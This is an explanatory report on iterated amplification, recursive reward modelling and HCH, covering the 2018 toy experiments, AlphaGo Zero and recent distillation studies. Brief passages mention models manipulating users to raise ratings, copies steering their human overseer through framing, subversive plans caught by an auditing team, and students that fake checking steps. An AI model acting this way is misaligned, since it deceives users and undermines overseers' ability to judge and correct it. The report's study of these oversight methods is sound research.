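# Which part is the agent in iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling?

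## What are the parts of these schemes, and why is it unclear which one is the agent?

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are two proposed methods for training AI systems to do work that no person can check unaided. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, is the main author of the first, and researchers at DeepMind proposed the second in 2018. Both rest on the idea that a person who cannot judge a powerful model's work alone may be able to with help from models that people already trust. In iterated amplification, a person works with several copies of the current model, a new version learns from what this team produces, and the cycle repeats. In recursive reward modelling, agents that have already been trained help a person judge the next agent's behaviour.

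Both schemes aim to produce an agent that is safe to use, but it is unclear which part of each scheme is the agent. In this report, an agent is a system whose behaviour we can usefully explain by saying that it chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Each scheme contains several things that might fit this definition: a neural network, a team made of a person and many copies of that network, an ideal process that the team only approximates, and a long series of successive models. Writers have used the word "agent" for more than one of these, sometimes within a single argument.

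### Tasks that nobody can judge

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, such as labels on example data, the score in a game, or a person's rating of an answer. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, notes that machine-learning theory usually assumes this signal is available, although in practice it has to come from somewhere. A program can compute it for the game of Go, and people can provide it for labelling images. Neither source is available for the tasks that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither carry out such a task nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. It is possible in principle to wait for the results,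 for instance by watching economic growth over several years, but feedback that slow is very hard to learn from.

Designers usually work around the problem with a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to go along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model that optimizes hard for reported satisfaction may raise it by keeping up false appearances or by manipulating users into giving high ratings.

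Iterated amplification tries to do without the proxy through decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. In OpenAI's example, nobody can judge the defence of an entire network at once. But a person can divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and can tell whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. If people can both divide the large task and handle the smallest pieces, they can build a training signal for the large task from signals for the small ones.

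It is still an open question whether people can usefully break down the tasks that matter most. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists which tasks can be usefully decomposed as an unsolved question. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding how far an experiment on one model bears on whether another model is covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Splitting such a question leaves pieces that still require difficult judgement, and the errors in those pieces tend to be correlated, so anyone who combines the answers as if they were independent will be overconfident. They say it is unclear whether iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling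 works for tasks of this kind.

### Two rounds with a personal assistant

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) explains the loop with the example of a superhuman personal assistant. In her notation, H is a human, A[t] is the trained model at the end of round t, and Amplify(H, A[t]) is the larger system that consists of H, many copies of A[t], and aids such as external memory. Christiano and colleagues write X for the trained model and leave out the round number. The overseer is the person or system that supplies the training signal, and at first that is H alone.

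H first trains A[0] by a cautious method such as imitation learning, in which the model learns to do what H would do. Cotra assumes for the example that A[0] is then nearly as capable as H and can understand instructions in English, write emails and put together a meeting schedule. It has no skills that H lacks, but it runs much faster, and H can run many copies of it at once.

The next step is amplification, which combines a person and several copies of a model into a system more capable than one copy. H asks one copy of A[0] to find the best time for the client's recurring team meetings, another to work out what to order for the client's lunch, and a third to balance the client's personal budget. H quickly gets their answers and combines them. The resulting system, Amplify(H, A[0]), is slower and more expensive than a single A[0], but it makes much better decisions.

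The next step is distillation, which means training one fast model to match, or to win the approval of, a slower and stronger system. Here Amplify(H, A[0]) is the overseer, and the model that learns from it is A[1]. In the second round, H works with copies of A[1] instead of A[0]. Each copy can do a task that needed the whole team in the first round, so H can divide up a larger task. Amplify(H, A[1]) then becomes the overseer for A[2], and so on. Cotra compares this loop to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose network learned to predict the results of its own search.

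The assumption of a nearly human-level start is convenient but misleading. A reader commented under Cotra's post that Christiano had said elsewhere that he would probably correct it. In the version that Christiano and colleagues describe, X begins by answering at random, so H gets nothing useful from the copies and answers a few easy questions alone. X learns to imitate those answers and becomes slightly useful, and H can then answer slightly harder questions with its help.

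Another reader of Cotra's post worked out how fast the team grows. Suppose A[0] is a rock, which gives no help, each round's team is one human with two copies of the current model, and every distillation is a perfect imitation. Then A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates three (a person with two such helpers), and A[n] imitates 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 people by the tenth round. Real distillation loses some ability. In Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an overview that includes comments by Christiano, amplification adds an amount *a* to the system's ability, distillation removes an amount *d*, and a round is worth running only if *a* is greater than *d*.

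### The argument that the result is aligned

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motives, not ability. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes H likes them is still aligned if it was trying to do what H wanted. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He warns in particular against equating a system's motives with the objective its designers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that fitness is what people want.

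Christiano's case for iterated amplification is an argument by induction. The process begins with something aligned, or else with an amplification step that works from any starting point. Three claims then have to hold in every round:

1. Amplification preserves alignment. If A[n] is aligned, so is Amplify(H, A[n]).
2. Distillation preserves alignment, as long as the overseer is "smart enough" relative to the model in training. If Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned and smart enough, A[n+1] is aligned.
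3. Amplification produces overseers that are smart enough.

If all three are true, every model in the series is aligned, however capable the later ones become. Christiano allows that the property passed along might instead be something like corrigibility, a model's disposition to keep its operators informed and able to correct it, but the argument has the same structure.

The third claim depends on the new model being stronger than the old one but much weaker than the team that trains it, so the team should be able to see through any harmful plan the new model makes. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes this ordering as two steps forward and one step back. Cotra's third condition is more demanding because it requires that at least some human experts can keep amplifying themselves to arbitrarily high ability.

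There is some evidence against taking even the weaker version for granted. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the results of AI-assisted evaluation as promising but mixed. Its example is CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of other models' output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. A team that does no better than its own AI member has nothing to teach the next model. However, this test paired a person with a single critic and did not divide a large task among many copies, so the result casts some doubt on the third claim but falls well short of refuting it.

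On the first claim, Zhu treats how to increase the abilities of aligned agents without introducing misaligned behaviour as an open question. Before anyone can test the claim, they need to settle how "aligned" applies to both a neural network, on one side of the step, and a team with a human member, on the other. If alignment is a matter of what something is trying to do, then both the network and the team must be capable of trying to do something. Cotra's conditions don't address this. Her condition on distillation starts from "an aligned agent H" and her condition on amplification starts from "an aligned agent A", so each uses the word "agent" for the step's input.

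### Five candidates

At least five things in the scheme have some claim to the title.

- The distilled model, X or A[n], is what Christiano and colleagues call "the agent" throughout their paper; they call Amplify(H, X) a "composite system". It is also the part that remains when training is over.
- The amplified system, Amplify(H, X), makes the better decisions, and the model learns from them. Zhu writes of an "amplified agent" that audits a "distilled agent" and punishes it for subversive plans, which makes two agents where Christiano and colleagues have one.
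- The human, H, is the only participant who wants anything before training starts. Christiano and colleagues locate the objective of the entire process in the way the human coordinates the copies, since there is no external measure of a good answer.
- The ideal limit is the process that every round is supposed to approximate. Christiano's name for it, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), is HCH: a person who consults perfect imitations of that person, who can do the same in their turn. If the training works, HCH is the best description of what the final model does.
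- The whole sequence of models has a direction that no single member has. Bowkis and colleagues describe a related plan for automating safety research, in which copies of Agent N, working with human researchers, gather the evidence that Agent N+1 is safe, and Agent N+1 then does the same for Agent N+2. A flaw that the first agent lets through can affect all the later ones.

The case for calling the human the agent is weaker than it first seems. Christiano has said that the human is not really essential, and that the process might well start from some simple core of corrigible reasoning instead. In their 2018 experiments, he and his colleagues used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human.

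### A dispute over one line of pseudocode

Readers of Cotra's post disagreed about what her notation means, and the disagreement turns on which thing the letter H stands for. Her pseudocode initialises the model A at random and then repeats a single line:

`A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))`

One commenter found two mistakes in it. The first was the random start, since there seems to be no point in amplifying a person with useless helpers. Someone else had already supplied the answer: H can ignore the helpers, so that the first pass amounts to Distill(H). The second alleged mistake is more interesting. Cotra's prose has the amplified system taking over "the role of H as the overseer", whereas her code keeps the same human in place for ever. The commenter proposed to bring the code into line with the prose:

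`A <- Distill(H)`
`H <- Amplify(H, A)`

Another reader objected that H is a human being, so it makes no sense to assign H a new value. In every round, an ordinary person oversees the training of the next model, and only the model helping that person changes.

Writing out the first few rounds shows that the two versions really are different algorithms. Both give A[0] = Distill(H) and A[1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[0])), and they part company at the third model. Cotra's line gives

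A[2] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[1])),

and the amended version gives

A[2] = Distill(Amplify(Amplify(H, A[0]), A[1])).

In Cotra's version, H replaces the old assistants with new ones. In the amended version, H keeps the old assistants and works with them to oversee the new ones, so H and the copies of A[0] together direct the copies of A[1], and the overseer gains another layer with every round.

The objector is right about the algorithm itself. Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), a critique of the scheme, writes the loop as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])) and notes that it always includes a human. Christiano and colleagues also keep H fixed. But the first commenter read Cotra's sentence correctly, because the overseer does change in every round. In that sentence, H names both a person and the job of overseer. The person does this job alone while A[0] is being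 trained, and then as one member of a team in later rounds.

We cannot tell from the formula how much H decides. Armstrong imagines a late round in which the problem is far beyond H's abilities, so H has to rely on the copies to summarise information and predict the results of various policies. The copies could push H towards any decision by how they phrase things. He adds that they could do this without conspiring, if they all shared a bias. H would then have hardly any effect on the algorithm's output, despite appearing in every line of it.

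### What is trained, what is deployed, and what sets the standard

Much of the confusion goes away if we stop asking for "the agent" and ask three narrower questions.

What do the designers train? The distilled model: training changes the weights of X, and it leaves H, as a person, outside the optimisation. (Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict H's decisions, so as to save H's time, but its job is to stand in for H inside the team.)

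In any given round, the amplified system supplies the standard of good behaviour. H's unaided opinion cannot be the standard, because the tasks are by assumption ones that H cannot judge. In a comment on Nguyen's overview, Christiano says that the overseer whose approval the model seeks is a team of human and AI, because an unaided person could not understand the model's behaviour.

The model can learn from the team in two ways. It can learn to produce what the team would produce, or it can learn to produce whatever the team rates highly. A commenter under Cotra's post found the word "overseer" misleading in the first case, because the team is being imitated and does not oversee anything. The commenter who counted the imitated humans thought that imitating the team is safe and optimising for its reward is not. Christiano says he prefers the second method, which trains the model on the team's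 approval.

Descriptions of these schemes differ on what people would deploy. OpenAI describes the end product as a totally automated system that solves large tasks directly, which would be the distilled model by itself. Cotra wants to use the method for each learned component of an AI that may also have components nobody trained, such as search or logic, and she notes that builders must make those preserve alignment too. Nguyen pictured a single system that carries out its own amplification and distillation and keeps improving. Christiano replied that he expected many separate systems with narrower skills, and that he hoped people would use the method whenever they train anything with deep learning.

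The answers can differ within a single project. Suppose a company runs the personal assistant scheme for ten rounds and then sells A[10]. H took part in every round, and the standard in the last round came from a team of copies that H coordinated. But the customer gets only the trained network, without H or the team.

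## What does the distilled model keep of the system it learned from?

The network the customer buys may have kept most of its team's ability but very little of the team's way of working. That matters to anyone who hopes to vouch for the network by citing the team's care. The toy experiment Christiano and colleagues ran in 2018 illustrates the difference well and is small enough to follow from start to finish.

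### How the 2018 algorithm runs

The algorithm trains two networks, X and H′. X answers questions. H′ stands in for H by predicting which subquestion H would ask next and what H would finally answer after seeing the subanswers. H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which is easier than solving whole problems, so Christiano and colleagues expected it to need much less data than X.

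Four processes run at the same time:

1. The program draws a question Q, and H answers it with help from X. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H gives a final answer A. The program stores the whole transcript.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts, learning to predict each of H's subquestions and final answers.
3. The program draws many more questions, and H′ answers them with X's help, just as H would. This time the program records only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
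4. X trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning, so that it comes to give in one step an answer that the team reached in several.

The team that X imitates therefore has no human in it. H's decisions reach X only through H′, and the team written as Amplify(H, X) is a pair of neural networks when it produces training data. Christiano and colleagues gave the copies of X in the team a running average of X's recent weights, rather than its current weights, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable.

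H′ has to keep training as X improves, because X's subanswers change. An H′ trained only on the useless subanswers of an early X would not have learned to use good ones, so H keeps supplying a few new transcripts throughout.

### One question, worked by hand

The first of the five tasks is permutation powering. A permutation σ sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. Here is one on eight elements:

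1→4, 2→6, 3→1, 4→7, 5→3, 6→8, 7→5, 8→2

We write σᵏ(x) for the result of applying σ to x k times. X sees the whole list of arrows and has to answer questions such as "what is σ¹³(1)?" H never sees the whole list, but it can look up a single arrow by asking for σ(x), and the answer is always correct. H sends every other subquestion to X.

H splits questions by halving the power, with one rule for even powers and another for odd ones:

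σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Thirteen is twice six plus one, so H asks X for σ⁶(1) and gets 4, then asks for σ⁶(4) and gets 7. H then looks up σ(7), which is 5. The program records the pair "σ¹³(1), 5", and X trains on it.

X could help with σ¹³ only because it had already learned σ⁶ in the same way. The team had found σ⁶(1) by asking for σ³(1), which is 5, and then σ³(5), which is 4. Cubes need no help from X, since H can follow three arrows (1→4→7→5). X therefore learns squares and cubes first, then the powers from 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. At each level the team splits the question once and relies on what X has already learned for the rest, so it never works through the whole tree of subquestions.

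### What the experiment found

In all five tasks, a short hand-written program replaced H. The table shows how the program split each task and how many times the researchers had to call it.

| Task | What X must answer | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where x ends up after k applications of σ | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable whose definition uses other variables | Look up the definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
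| Union find | The label on the group of connected points that contains x | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance from one point of a network to another | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern such as `0**1**` | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first star, and add the results | 10,000 |

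Christiano and colleagues compared X with a supervised network, which was trained on the correct answers. The tasks all have direct solutions, which OpenAI said the researchers pretended not to know. X did about as well as the supervised network on every task and needed at most modestly more training steps. The supervised network needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while the amplification runs needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H.

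Using fewer labels takes more computation. The program runs both X and H′ between three and ten times to produce one (Q, A) pair. X then trains on the pair about ten times before the program drops it from the dataset. Producing a pair therefore takes roughly as much computation as learning from it, so the total per question is about double that of training alone.

Distillation lost very little ability on these tasks, but the tasks suit the method because H's way of splitting them is always correct and easy to predict. Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real problems. They also expect realistic tasks to need many more calls to H.

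### How errors build up, and what stops them

X always scores a little below the team because it imitates the team's answers imperfectly. The team scores a little below X's score on problems one level easier, because it needs several of X's answers to those problems to be right at once. Accuracy on permutation powering therefore falls slightly with each level of difficulty.

Without correction, these small losses would compound. A wildcard question with six stars splits into two questions with five stars, then four with four stars, and eventually 32 with one star each. If X answers each of those 32 correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets them all right is 0.99³², or about 0.72.

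The actual algorithm distils at every level instead of splitting all the way down, but the arithmetic is much the same. Suppose X reproduces a correct team answer 99% of the time, and any wrong subanswer spoils the result. In permutation powering, the team needs two answers from the level below, so if *a* is X's accuracy on one level, its accuracy on the next is 0.99 × *a*². Starting from 99% on squares and cubes, X's accuracy would fall to 97% on the next level, then 93%, 86%, and 73% on the powers from 32 to 63.

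The experiment avoided this decline partly because X's error rate does not stay at 1%. X keeps training at all levels, and the team's answers on squares and cubes quickly become perfect because H can look them up. Some of the hand-written programs also catch mistakes. For the shortest path, H gets one candidate for the first step from X and a second that is either another answer from X or a randomly chosen neighbouring point. H checks whether each candidate is next to the starting point, and if both are, it keeps the one that seems closer to the goal. When subanswers contradict each other, H can return a question mark instead of a guess.

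Voting is another remedy. If three independent copies answer each subquestion and the system takes the majority answer, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%, and the chance that all 32 answers are correct rises from 0.72 to about 0.99. But copies of the same network are not independent and will often make the same mistake.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) shows how errors can build up in a simpler loop, and how to reduce them. A model answers problems slightly harder than those it trained on, then trains on its own answers, with no team and no splitting of problems. Poor answers in one round produce a weaker model, which gives poorer answers in the next. On addition problems, a growing share of the model's answers were wrong because they were too short, so a filter can check for short answers. For multiplication, the researchers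 took a majority vote among five models trained separately from different random starting points. Their votes are more independent than those of five copies of one model would be, but this requires training five models.

### The decomposition does not survive training

X can match the team's answers without working the way the team does. Christiano and colleagues write that the hierarchical decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that what X learns will generally not mirror it. X has no recursive structure. The team splits tasks into subquestions only to generate training data, so X may solve a task in a totally different way, for instance with shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

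The permutation above has such a shortcut. Element 1 lies on a loop of five elements, 1→4→7→5→3→1. Thirteen steps around this loop end in the same place as three, so σ¹³(1) = σ³(1) = 5. A network that had learned to find loops would give the right answer without working out σ⁶. A network might also compute the square of the entire permutation in one layer, the fourth power in the next, and so on, for all elements at once, whereas the team follows one element at a time. The published results measure accuracy, and we can't tell from accuracy whether X learned one of these methods or a different one.

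This limits what we can learn from the transcripts. A reader can confirm from them that H split σ¹³ correctly, but they contain nothing about loops. In a realistic case, the transcripts might show a team weighing the costs and benefits of a transit plan in a sensible order, while the network that learned from the team might reach the same verdicts by recognising plans that resemble approved ones. The team and the network would agree on ordinary plans but could disagree on unusual ones.

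Christiano and colleagues count it as an advantage that X need not keep the team's structure. Solving an interesting problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole, and none of their five decompositions would be efficient if a computer simply ran it in full. If X had to keep that structure, it would be inefficient too.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out that a model can't always learn to do in one call what it can do in many. When a problem splits again and again, the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while a single call performs a fixed amount of computation. Their example is multiplying large whole numbers. A person or a model can compute 384 × 19 by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and splitting those again. But a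 small, simple neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even from millions of correct examples, and training it on its own answers would normally make the task harder still.

So on a hard enough problem, a distilled model can be as good as its team only if it has found a better method than the team's.

Cotra similarly describes the end product of iterated amplification as just another learned model, whose weights came from an unusual training procedure. She mainly takes this as a reason to expect that it will run as fast and as cheaply as models trained in other ways, though she leaves open what the training would cost. Her description also implies that the model's history gives it no special structure that an inspector could rely on. A later section covers the separate question of whether the model keeps the team's aims.

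### When the decomposition can be kept

Evans and colleagues describe a version of the scheme in which one network learns both to answer questions directly and, from human demonstrations, to split a question and combine the answers. After training, a single call gives a quick answer that may be wrong. If the user can wait, the network can split the question, call itself on the pieces and combine the results into a more reliable answer, which improves with more computing time.

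They suggest that if the network's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, a program can accept its quick answer when confidence is high and use the slow process otherwise. They think this could make up for imperfect distillation, which they expect to be normal. Errors are usually larger on inputs unlike those in training, so the program would most need the slow process for those inputs.

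Under this arrangement, the deployed system can change from one question to the next. An easy question goes to the distilled model alone, and a hard one goes to a team of its copies. A safety argument that covers only a single call to the model would leave out the hard questions. In the 2018 version, too, the designers could have kept H′ after training and run it with X, so discarding the decomposition was a choice.

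### AlphaGo Zero plays with its search attached

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example of a system that keeps its amplification. Its single neural network takes a Go position as input and outputs *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of who will win. The program chooses its moves with a tree search, which explores many possible continuations, using *p* to decide which moves to explore and *v* to judge the positions they lead to. The search produces new move probabilities, π, based on how often it visited each move, and these are usually much better than *p*.

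As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, the program plays games against itself with this search, and training then pulls the network towards the results. The network's weights, θ, change so as to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual winner of the game. The first term penalises bad predictions of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. In Cotra's comparison, the search is the amplification and this training is the distillation. Google DeepMind (2017) describes the next step of the cycle as recombining the updated network with the search algorithm.

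Silver and colleagues also measured how well the network plays without the search. They held a tournament in which each program that used search had five seconds per move, and rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
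| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points to the network's rating. A 200-point lead gives a 75% chance of winning, or odds of three to one. If every further 200 points triples the odds, the complete program would be favoured to beat its own network by more than 100,000 to one.

Without search, the network still keeps much of the system's strength. It evaluates the board once and picks the move it gives the highest probability, and it plays almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors. Cotra describes the loop as running until the network can no longer learn how the search would change its probabilities, at which point searching would add nothing. AlphaGo Zero was still far from that point after 40 days and 29 million games.

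AlphaGo Zero is therefore the amplified system, and the distilled network is one of its parts. Anyone who tested only the network would have concluded that DeepMind had built a program slightly weaker than the one from 2015. The same mistake is possible with any model that users run inside a larger system, including language models that call copies of themselves.

Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between iterated amplification and AlphaGo Zero is that iterated amplification has no external objective. AlphaGo Zero's training loss includes the winner of each game, so the network can't drift far from good play without losing. If X and its team come to share a mistaken idea of a good answer, there is no final score to reveal it.

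### Distilling teams of language models

Many researchers now distil slow language-model systems into faster ones, usually to save money. Few of them had iterated amplification in mind, but their work gives a better idea of what happens with messy problems than the toy tasks do.

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) distilled a debate among five copies of a model into a single model. Each copy worked on a problem, read the others' reasoning and revised its own over several rounds, and the single model then learned from the record. In 120 experiments with various models and datasets, this improved the single model's performance by 4.8% on average and left it slightly behind the full debate. The gains averaged 4–6% on the kind of problem used in training and 1–3% on other kinds.

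A language model can learn more from a record like this than X could learn from (Q, A) pairs, because the record includes the reasoning. In a pilot study, Luo and colleagues found that training on final answers alone tended to produce a model that overfitted the task and generalised poorly. Their most stable results came from training a second model to score individual steps of reasoning, then rewarding the student for steps that scored well. The 2018 method, which passes on only answers, may therefore not carry over to language models unchanged.

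The student's size limited how much it could learn. A student with 0.6 billion parameters gained nothing from adding debaters beyond five, and sometimes got worse. One with 8 billion parameters kept improving up to 20 debaters, but by less each time. In iterated amplification, the imitated team grows exponentially from round to round, so a network of fixed size would eventually stop benefiting from a larger team, as the smaller student did. Distillation would then lose as much as amplification had added, and at that point, according to Nguyen's overview, another round is no longer worth running.

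These gains may also overstate what the team contributes. In the main experiments the debaters were copies of a model with 27 or 32 billion parameters and the students were smaller, so some of the improvement may come from learning from a larger model. X, by contrast, learns from a team of its own copies. Luo and colleagues also compared their method with one in which a model learns from its own attempts, without debate. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, learning without debate gained 0.99% and their method gained 1.62%, so most of the benefit there was available without a team.

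A more basic difference from the case Christiano cares about is that Luo and colleagues checked the debaters' answers against known correct ones and kept only reasoning that led to the right result. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search for information and write reports, describes similar filtering in a project called Chain-of-Agents, where a team of specialised agents solved tasks. A four-stage filter removed trivial or incorrect cases, leaving 16,433 examples to train a single model. In both projects, the student learns from the team's work with the failures removed. On a task that nobody can judge, the failures can't be removed, so the student will learn from them as well.

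### Copying the look of the reasoning

A student that learns from written reasoning may keep the team's method in a form that people can read, and Luo and colleagues have some evidence for this. They had another language model rate samples of the students' work, and the average score for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 before distillation to 4.07 after their best-performing method. But the rater judged only the text, and a student can learn to write something that reads like a check without checking anything.

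*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) documents a case in which the students could imitate only the shape of the teacher's reasoning. The teacher procedure was a backtracking search, which tries a guess, follows it until something goes wrong, then goes back and tries another. Every language model tested failed to learn this search. The students learned to write down a verdict for each check, but the verdict no longer depended on the evidence. The paper's explanation is that such a search cannot be faithfully written as reasoning that runs straight from beginning to end. In cryptarithms, puzzles where symbols stand for digits, nothing in the early steps justifies the correct guess, and only one puzzle in 659 could be solved using just steps that the model could carry out in order.

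Correct answers don't rule this out. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of models that learned medical reasoning from written examples, found that their answers improved while their reasoning got worse. Among steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, the share with factual errors rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. A model could wrongly exclude a disease and still pass a test that marks only the final answer, either because a later step made up for the mistake or because the mistake concerned an option that was wrong anyway.

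The gap can become obvious when the student has to act over many steps. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned to search the web from GPT-4.1's records. On an example task where GPT-4.1 makes steady progress, the student keeps issuing similar queries and makes none. Such students usually train only on the teacher's successful attempts, so they may see few examples of recovering from a dead end. Luo and colleagues instead gave priority to records in which a debater made a mistake and then corrected it.

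*MAGA* (2026) offers a rare measurement of where a student's behaviour comes from. It distils several teachers, each a specialist in one domain, into a single model that operates several kinds of device. The paper compares the student's actions with the teachers' on 900 single-step tasks. In 61.5% of cases the student did what the relevant specialist would have done, and in another 14.8% it matched only a specialist from the wrong domain. The remaining 23.7% of actions matched no teacher. Most of these were mistakes, but some, 3.0% of all actions, were correct.

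A student can pick up behaviour that no teacher had, and sometimes does better than the system it learned from. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026), the slow system was GPT-5.4-mini reasoning at length, and the fast one was the same model without that reasoning. The researchers condensed lessons from 50 training episodes into written rules and gave them to the fast version. On four benchmarks, the rules recovered between 55% and more than 100% of the difference in performance, while the fast version produced roughly a fifth to a third as much output as the slow one. The fast version did better than the slow one on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, because the slow version has to work out the right procedure again each time and occasionally gets it wrong.

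One of those chores was to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Without the rules, the fast version put the tomato in without cooling it, then issued the command "look" twenty times in a row until it ran out of steps. With the rules, it cooled the tomato first and finished the task in 30 steps. Here the lessons of the slow process are in a text that anyone can read and correct, and the network's weights are unchanged.

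## Is the ideal limit of the process an agent?

In practice, a distilled model differs from the team it is trained to imitate, sometimes for the better. If every distillation instead produced a perfect copy, and the rounds continued until another one would change nothing, the model and the team would give the same answer to every question. This end state is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and it is the only candidate for the agent that nobody could ever build. Many safety arguments for iterated amplification are about HCH, so it matters whether HCH can have aims and whether we could infer anything about a trained model from those aims.

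### A person with a machine that imitates the person

Christiano defines HCH through a man called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. When Hugh asks it something, he in effect consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano called this the best way he then knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it has plenty of problems.

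Rafael Harth, a reader of the post, points out that HCH is a family of schemes, because someone has to choose the person and how long each copy has to think. Another reader, cousin_it, asked what a modest version could do, with ten levels of people who each think for one day and ask ten questions. That comes to 1,111,111,111 people, or about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that the people in such a tree could start without calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, at least if the copies could pass each other pointers to longer texts, though he said most people are less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

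The pointers belong to a stronger version of the scheme. In weak HCH, a copy receives a question, may ask subquestions, returns an answer and then stops existing. A reader, Vaniver, noted that a weak tree working on a mathematical conjecture might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. In strong HCH, copies can also message each other directly, share a memory and return to a copy they have already consulted, so a lemma in the shared memory needs proving only once. According to Zhu's FAQ, most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, whereas Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

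### When the definition settles the answer

Write H(q, M) for the answer that a person gives to question q with a model M to consult. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses the name imitative amplification for the version in which M learns to copy the team's answers. Its limit is a fixed point, where copying the team no longer changes M:

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

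Training would reach the ideal limit only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time. Even then, the equation may have one solution, many or none, because M appears on both sides.

The equation has exactly one solution if H always makes progress. Suppose every question has a size, a whole number, and that H answers questions of size zero alone and otherwise asks only about smaller ones, whatever replies come back. Suppose also that H always reacts the same way to the same replies. Let M and M′ both satisfy the equation. They agree on questions of size zero, because H's answers there don't depend on the model. If they agree on every question smaller than n, then on a question of size n H asks both the same first subquestion, gets the same reply, therefore asks the same second subquestion, and ends with the same answer. By induction, M and M′ agree on everything. The permutation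 task from 2018 works like this, since σ¹³ leads to σ⁶, which leads to σ³, which H can look up.

At the other extreme, someone asks H whether the machine is trustworthy, and H puts the same question to the machine and repeats the reply. Then H(q, M) is just M(q), and the equation says that M(q) = M(q). "Yes" satisfies it, and so do "no" and any other string of words. Vaniver describes this strategy as an infinite tower that never does any work. There may also be no solution at all: if H always returns the opposite of the machine's reply, neither "yes" nor "no" is consistent. (A machine that answers at random, with equal odds, would be.)

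A less contrived H could also produce strange solutions. cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined when questions can lead back to themselves, even with H fully specified. He said that if a bad solution exists, designers have to rule it out rather than count on a training method to find the good one.

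Vaniver suggested that Hugh could avoid loops by attaching to each subquestion either a count of how often he has already divided the problem or the whole chain of questions that led to it. A copy that is stuck could also say so. Richard Kennaway, who had raised the problem, doubted that much of the scheme would be left. If Hugh sends on only smaller questions and does the rest of the work himself, the machine gives the same answer he would have reached alone, only faster. This is fair, but Hugh would have needed three million years to reach that answer without the machine.

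### What a depth limit and a starting model add

A depth limit gets rid of the circular definition. Start with any model M₀, which might be a machine that returns blank pages, and define each later model from the one before it:

Mₙ₊₁(q) = H(q, Mₙ).

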